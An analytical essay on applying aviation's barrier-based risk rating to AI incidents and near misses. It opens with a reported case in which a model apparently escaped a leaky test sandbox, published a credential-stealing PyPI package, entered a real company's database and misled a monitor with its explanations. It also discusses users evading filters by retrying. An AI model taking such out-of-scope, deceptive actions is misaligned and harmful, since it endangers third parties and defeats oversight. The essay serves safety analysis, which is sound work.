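The September assessment covers four incidents in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Mythos 5 reached the internet and decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It planned to steal login details from its fictional target when the target installed the package. It made this decision near the 67th action of the session and first succeeded in uploading the package near the 1,400th, having spent much of the time in between trying to register an account. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies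 that install new packages in closed environments to check them. One of those systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Some harm had therefore already happened. If the analyst treats unauthorised access to one company's database as minor damage, that part of the event scores 100, since nothing prevented it. The event could credibly have escalated to a package that steals login details from many ordinary users, which the analyst might treat as equivalent to a major accident. The sandbox, the model's training and PyPI's registration checks had all failed. The remaining barriers were the security companies' scanning and PyPI's removal of the package, both outside Anthropic's control. Rating these barriers "minimal" gives an index of 101, slightly above the 100 for the harm that occurred. An analyst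 who thinks only luck kept ordinary users from installing the package within that hour would score the escalation 500.

The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. The timeout gets no credit as a barrier because nobody had set the time limit to protect PyPI's users.

For the research model, replay changes the rating. If the imagined accident is again major, an analyst who credits the model with stopping itself and grades that restraint as "effective" enters 10. But the restraint has a success rate of about 5.5% and no cyber safeguards running behind it, so the column should be "not effective" and the index 500.

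The testers' mistaken belief that the environment was isolated weakened several layers at once. Because of it, they ran the models without cyber safeguards, which is standard practice for such tests. They also told the models that they were offline, which made it easier for Mythos 5 to explain away signs that it was attacking real systems. Its written explanations then misled the offline monitor when Anthropic tested that monitor. A list of safeguards drawn up before the test might have shown four separate barriers, but at least three of them depended on the isolation being real.

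The live escape monitor is a more practical remedy than turning on every production safeguard, because it can run during a security test without blocking the exercise. The cyber classifiers among those safeguards would have ended the exercises almost as soon as they began. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but it gives no miss rate.

A clear statement of which systems were in scope would have been another barrier, but none of the four prompts included one. The researchers tested this missing barrier by adding it to the transcripts. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of trials when a reminder to stay within the task came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. For Opus 4.7, a notice on the real company's system that access was not permitted reduced how often the model engaged with the system from about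 69% of trials to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. An analyst who wants to count an instruction as a barrier should therefore check how it was worded and how long before the action the model received it.

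## What changes when the method leaves aviation

ICAO states that ERC was not designed or envisaged for use outside aviation. Even within aviation, an organisation that doesn't operate aircraft first has to build a barrier model for its own work. ARMS takes a looser view, allowing in its FAQ that the concepts behind ERC and SIRA can apply to "non-flying aviation organisations and other types of risk".

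The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because ARMS was referring to the concepts and ICAO to the whole method, with its rows, columns and numbers. "Other types of risk" may also have meant only an airline's security or environmental risks. Neither body cites a trial in another industry. The ratings of the hospital's infusion-pump command used ERC's numbers as well as its concepts, so they went further than either source supports. How much that matters depends on how closely the AI system resembles an airline, which varies widely.

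### No agreed list of accidents

The European aviation scheme sorts events into ten key risk areas. The list can be short because aircraft all do much the same thing. Each area also suggests which barriers to look for. An analyst who reads "airborne collision", for example, thinks of the controller, TCAS and the pilots' own lookout.

AI has lists of harms instead. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives seven types of harm to choose from when reporting an incident: physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest or critical infrastructure, and harm to human rights, plus an "other" option. These types describe what was harmed, not how the harm happened. Physical harm might come from an overdose, a chatbot's bad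 advice about mixing cleaning products, or a self-driving car, and the barriers against those three accidents have almost nothing in common.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a list of accidents. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the code specifies four high-risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. These cover some of the worst outcomes, but an overdose from an infusion pump doesn't fit easily into any of them.

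A developer could avoid the problem by writing a list for each service. For the hospital's agent, the list might contain an overdose, an underdose, a pump that stops, and a drug meant for another patient. Staff could agree on the barriers against each in an afternoon or two. Nobody could do the same for a general chatbot that millions of people use for everything from homework to medical advice.

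Unlike accidents, some AI harms continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". Their main example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The harm builds up over many conversations, so an analyst can't pick out the one that nearly became an accident. ERC requires a moment when the outcome was still open, and these harms have no such moment.

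Such harms also fit badly on a severity scale. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of criteria for international escalation to ten incidents, including this one and a wave of sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. These two incidents each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm but did not reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine categories. The paper still records both as escalated, apparently on the assessors' judgement.

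Question 2 is harder for a chatbot's developer than for an airline. An airline can follow a flight until it lands, but the developer usually can't see what happens after a user receives an answer. The later barriers might include the user's lack of skill, the difficulty of buying materials, or an alert shopkeeper, and the developer can only guess how well they work. It seems safer to count only barriers that somebody can inspect, even though this makes some events look worse than they were. The hospital has less need to guess because it can test the dose limit in its own pumps.

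### A blocked user can try again

When a filter blocks a request, the user often rewords it and sends it again, whereas a windshear detector that keeps one aircraft out of trouble doesn't make the next windshear more likely.

If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

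1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a set of safeguards that lets through one attempt in 1,000, so that *p* = 0.001, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An analyst who rated the thousand blocks one at a time would find each one well protected, even though someone who planned from the start to make a thousand attempts was more likely than not to succeed.

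The remedy is to treat the whole series of attempts as the event. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, already requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for AI and criticise SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, for its focus on "a single incident".

Once the series of attempts is treated as the event, anything that limits the number of attempts counts as a barrier. If the service suspends an account after five blocks, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 0.5%. If the same person can open 200 accounts, it goes back to 63%. An analyst who looked only at the filter would miss these differences, because the filter is equally good in all three cases. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps trying after a block, except that the developer can end its session.

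The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose one request in 1,000 always gets through and the others never do. The average pass rate is still 0.001, but a user who keeps sending the same request has a 0.1% chance of success after a thousand attempts, the same as after one. Real users reword their requests, so this example understates the risk. The formula can understate it too, because people learn from each block and can share wordings that work.

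Learning of this kind also makes a barrier's record go out of date sooner. ERC analysts grade a barrier on how it usually performs, which makes sense for equipment that stays much the same for years. But a developer may replace the model behind a filter several times a year, so a grade based on tests from months ago may describe a version no longer in use.

### Totals that follow traffic

When probabilities are small, the risks of separate attempts can be added together. Forty attempts, each with a probability of 0.001, carry a combined risk of about 4%, whether one adds the probabilities or uses the formula. ERC totals are less reliable because they give too much weight to well-protected events, as with the cigarette reports.

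An airline handles thousands of reports a year, so the distortion stays limited. A large AI service may block that many outputs in an hour. The example below compares two invented months at such a service. Between them, traffic grows by 30%, and the developer fixes a weakness that had been letting dangerous outputs reach the last filter.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million | 130 million |
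| Blocks with an index of 1 | 900,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Blocks with an index of 50 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Blocks with an index of 502 | 20 | 5 |
| Total index | 1,410,040 | 1,822,510 |
| Total index per million requests | 14,100 | 14,019 |

The number of serious near misses fell by three quarters, but the total rose by 29%. Leaving out the blocks with an index of 1, as airlines usually do, hardly helps, because the rest still rises by 28%. Dividing by the number of requests removes the effect of traffic, but the result barely changes. The 20 serious events made up only 0.7% of March's total, so almost any change in them would have little effect on it.

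A wider scale does better. If the three kinds of block had the European values for A, X6 and X2 (0, 1 and 10,000), the total would fall from 210,000 to 63,000. But 20 judgements would determine nearly the whole figure, a drawback also seen in EASA's data. The simplest indicator is probably the number of red events per 100 million requests, which falls from 20 to about 4.

Analysts would also need about 15,000 hours to rate March's blocks at one minute each. Rating a random sample would take less time, but a sample of 1,000 blocks has about a 98% chance of containing none of the 20 that matter. It would be better to have software sort the blocks by how many layers each output had passed. Analysts could then rate every output that reached the last layer and a small random sample of the rest. The method depends on logs that record which layers an output passed, and it would miss outputs that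 no filter blocked.

For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring", which they take from banking. A bank expects some fraud, and managers step in when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

The same idea works for blocks at the last filter. If a service normally has 20 independent blocks a month, chance alone would rarely take the number above about 33, so a month with 40 deserves an investigation. The baseline is the weak point, because Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will set their own unless common categories are agreed on first, and a developer with a poor filter could treat a bad month as normal.

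### What the incident rules make of a blocked output

A blocked output can be classed as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call an event an "AI incident" if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and an "AI hazard" if it "could plausibly lead to" harm. They count near misses as hazards. A "serious AI hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to a death, serious damage or a disaster.

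The command to multiply every patient's dose by ten would count as a serious hazard, which roughly answers ERC's question 1. But it would get that label whether the first filter caught it with three barriers remaining or the last filter caught it with none. One could argue that an event with strong barriers remaining doesn't "plausibly" lead to harm. That would bring the remaining barriers into the definition, but only as a yes or no.

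The hazard category also covers both events, such as a blocked command, and "circumstances", such as a continuing weakness in the filter. ARMS separates the two, so an airline would rate the event with ERC and the continuing weakness with SIRA.

The OECD's reporting form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The options for severity are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". If these are read as a scale, an event in which only luck saved a ward full of patients ranks below one that caused a minor injury. None of the criteria covers the safeguards that remained. The closest, which is optional, covers the system's autonomy, with options such as "human-in-the-loop". It shows whether a person was normally involved, but not whether that person would have caught this output. The form also lets submitters add further information, so a developer could describe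 the remaining barriers there.

EU law is narrower. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Gomez and colleagues, all four categories of serious incident require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. A provider would therefore not have to report the blocked command, or the version in which the command ran and the ward happened to be empty, although ERC gives the second event its highest index.

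The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announces draft guidance on Article 73, lists early detection of risks among the aims of the reporting duty. That aim is hard to reconcile with a duty that applies only after harm occurs, and guidance can explain a legal definition but not widen it. Many providers also have more time to prepare. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

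The code of practice for general-purpose models includes incident reporting too, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reporting as of April 2026. Companies sometimes report anyway. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

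In California, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the triggers again involve actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if somebody is harmed as a result. Gomez and colleagues identify one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. A blocked output might qualify under that exception, no matter how many safeguards remained behind the one that worked.

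An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to mention which safeguards remained. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

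None of these rules and frameworks, then, appears to grade an event by the safeguards that remained.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals pay more attention to near misses but don't grade them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices in designing a reporting system. One is the "level of risk materialization", which determines whether the system accepts near misses or only harm. Others concern anonymity, enforcement, and what happens after a report. These choices come before any rating, because ERC is useless without reports, but they don't help an office decide which of two near misses to investigate first.

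The escalation criteria from Gomez and colleagues are closer to ERC. The last of the eight covers near misses. It is met when a closely averted incident revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries, and the result is an "alert", the middle of three outcomes. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe such events as revealing "inadequately mitigated risks", which is close to asking about barriers.

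One of the ten test cases shows how the two methods differ. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on their five-point scale and the potential harm at 4 to 5, which resulted in an alert. An ERC analyst would note that nothing kept the researchers out and that it was only luck that the people who got in were researchers. If the potential harm is equivalent to a major accident, the index is 500, which is red.

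The test has an advantage over ERC because it directs attention to other systems with the same weakness. ERC covers one event and leaves other systems to later work. A yes-or-no answer is also enough for an international body that only has to decide whether to warn others. But "closely averted" has no definition, so the assessor judges the barriers without having to write that judgement down, and the answer doesn't rank the events that pass. The order of the criteria also matters. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged ricin poisoning plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so they never applied the near-miss test to it. An airline would normally rate a report before such facts were settled and correct the rating later.

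Adding a version of question 2 to the OECD's form would take only one more box with four options. The answers would separate the blocked commands that deserve a regulator's time from the great majority that don't. But the developer would fill in the box, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of danger and have the least institutional incentive to report it. If "minimal" brought an investigation and "effective" brought nothing, developers would rate many near misses "effective" even when little protection had remained.

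A regulator could reduce that temptation by asking the developer for facts instead of a grade. The developer would report which layers the output had passed, which one stopped it, and which later ones it had since tested on the same output. The regulator's analysts could then choose the column. They would need to keep the answers confidential, because a list of failed layers would help anyone planning the next attempt.
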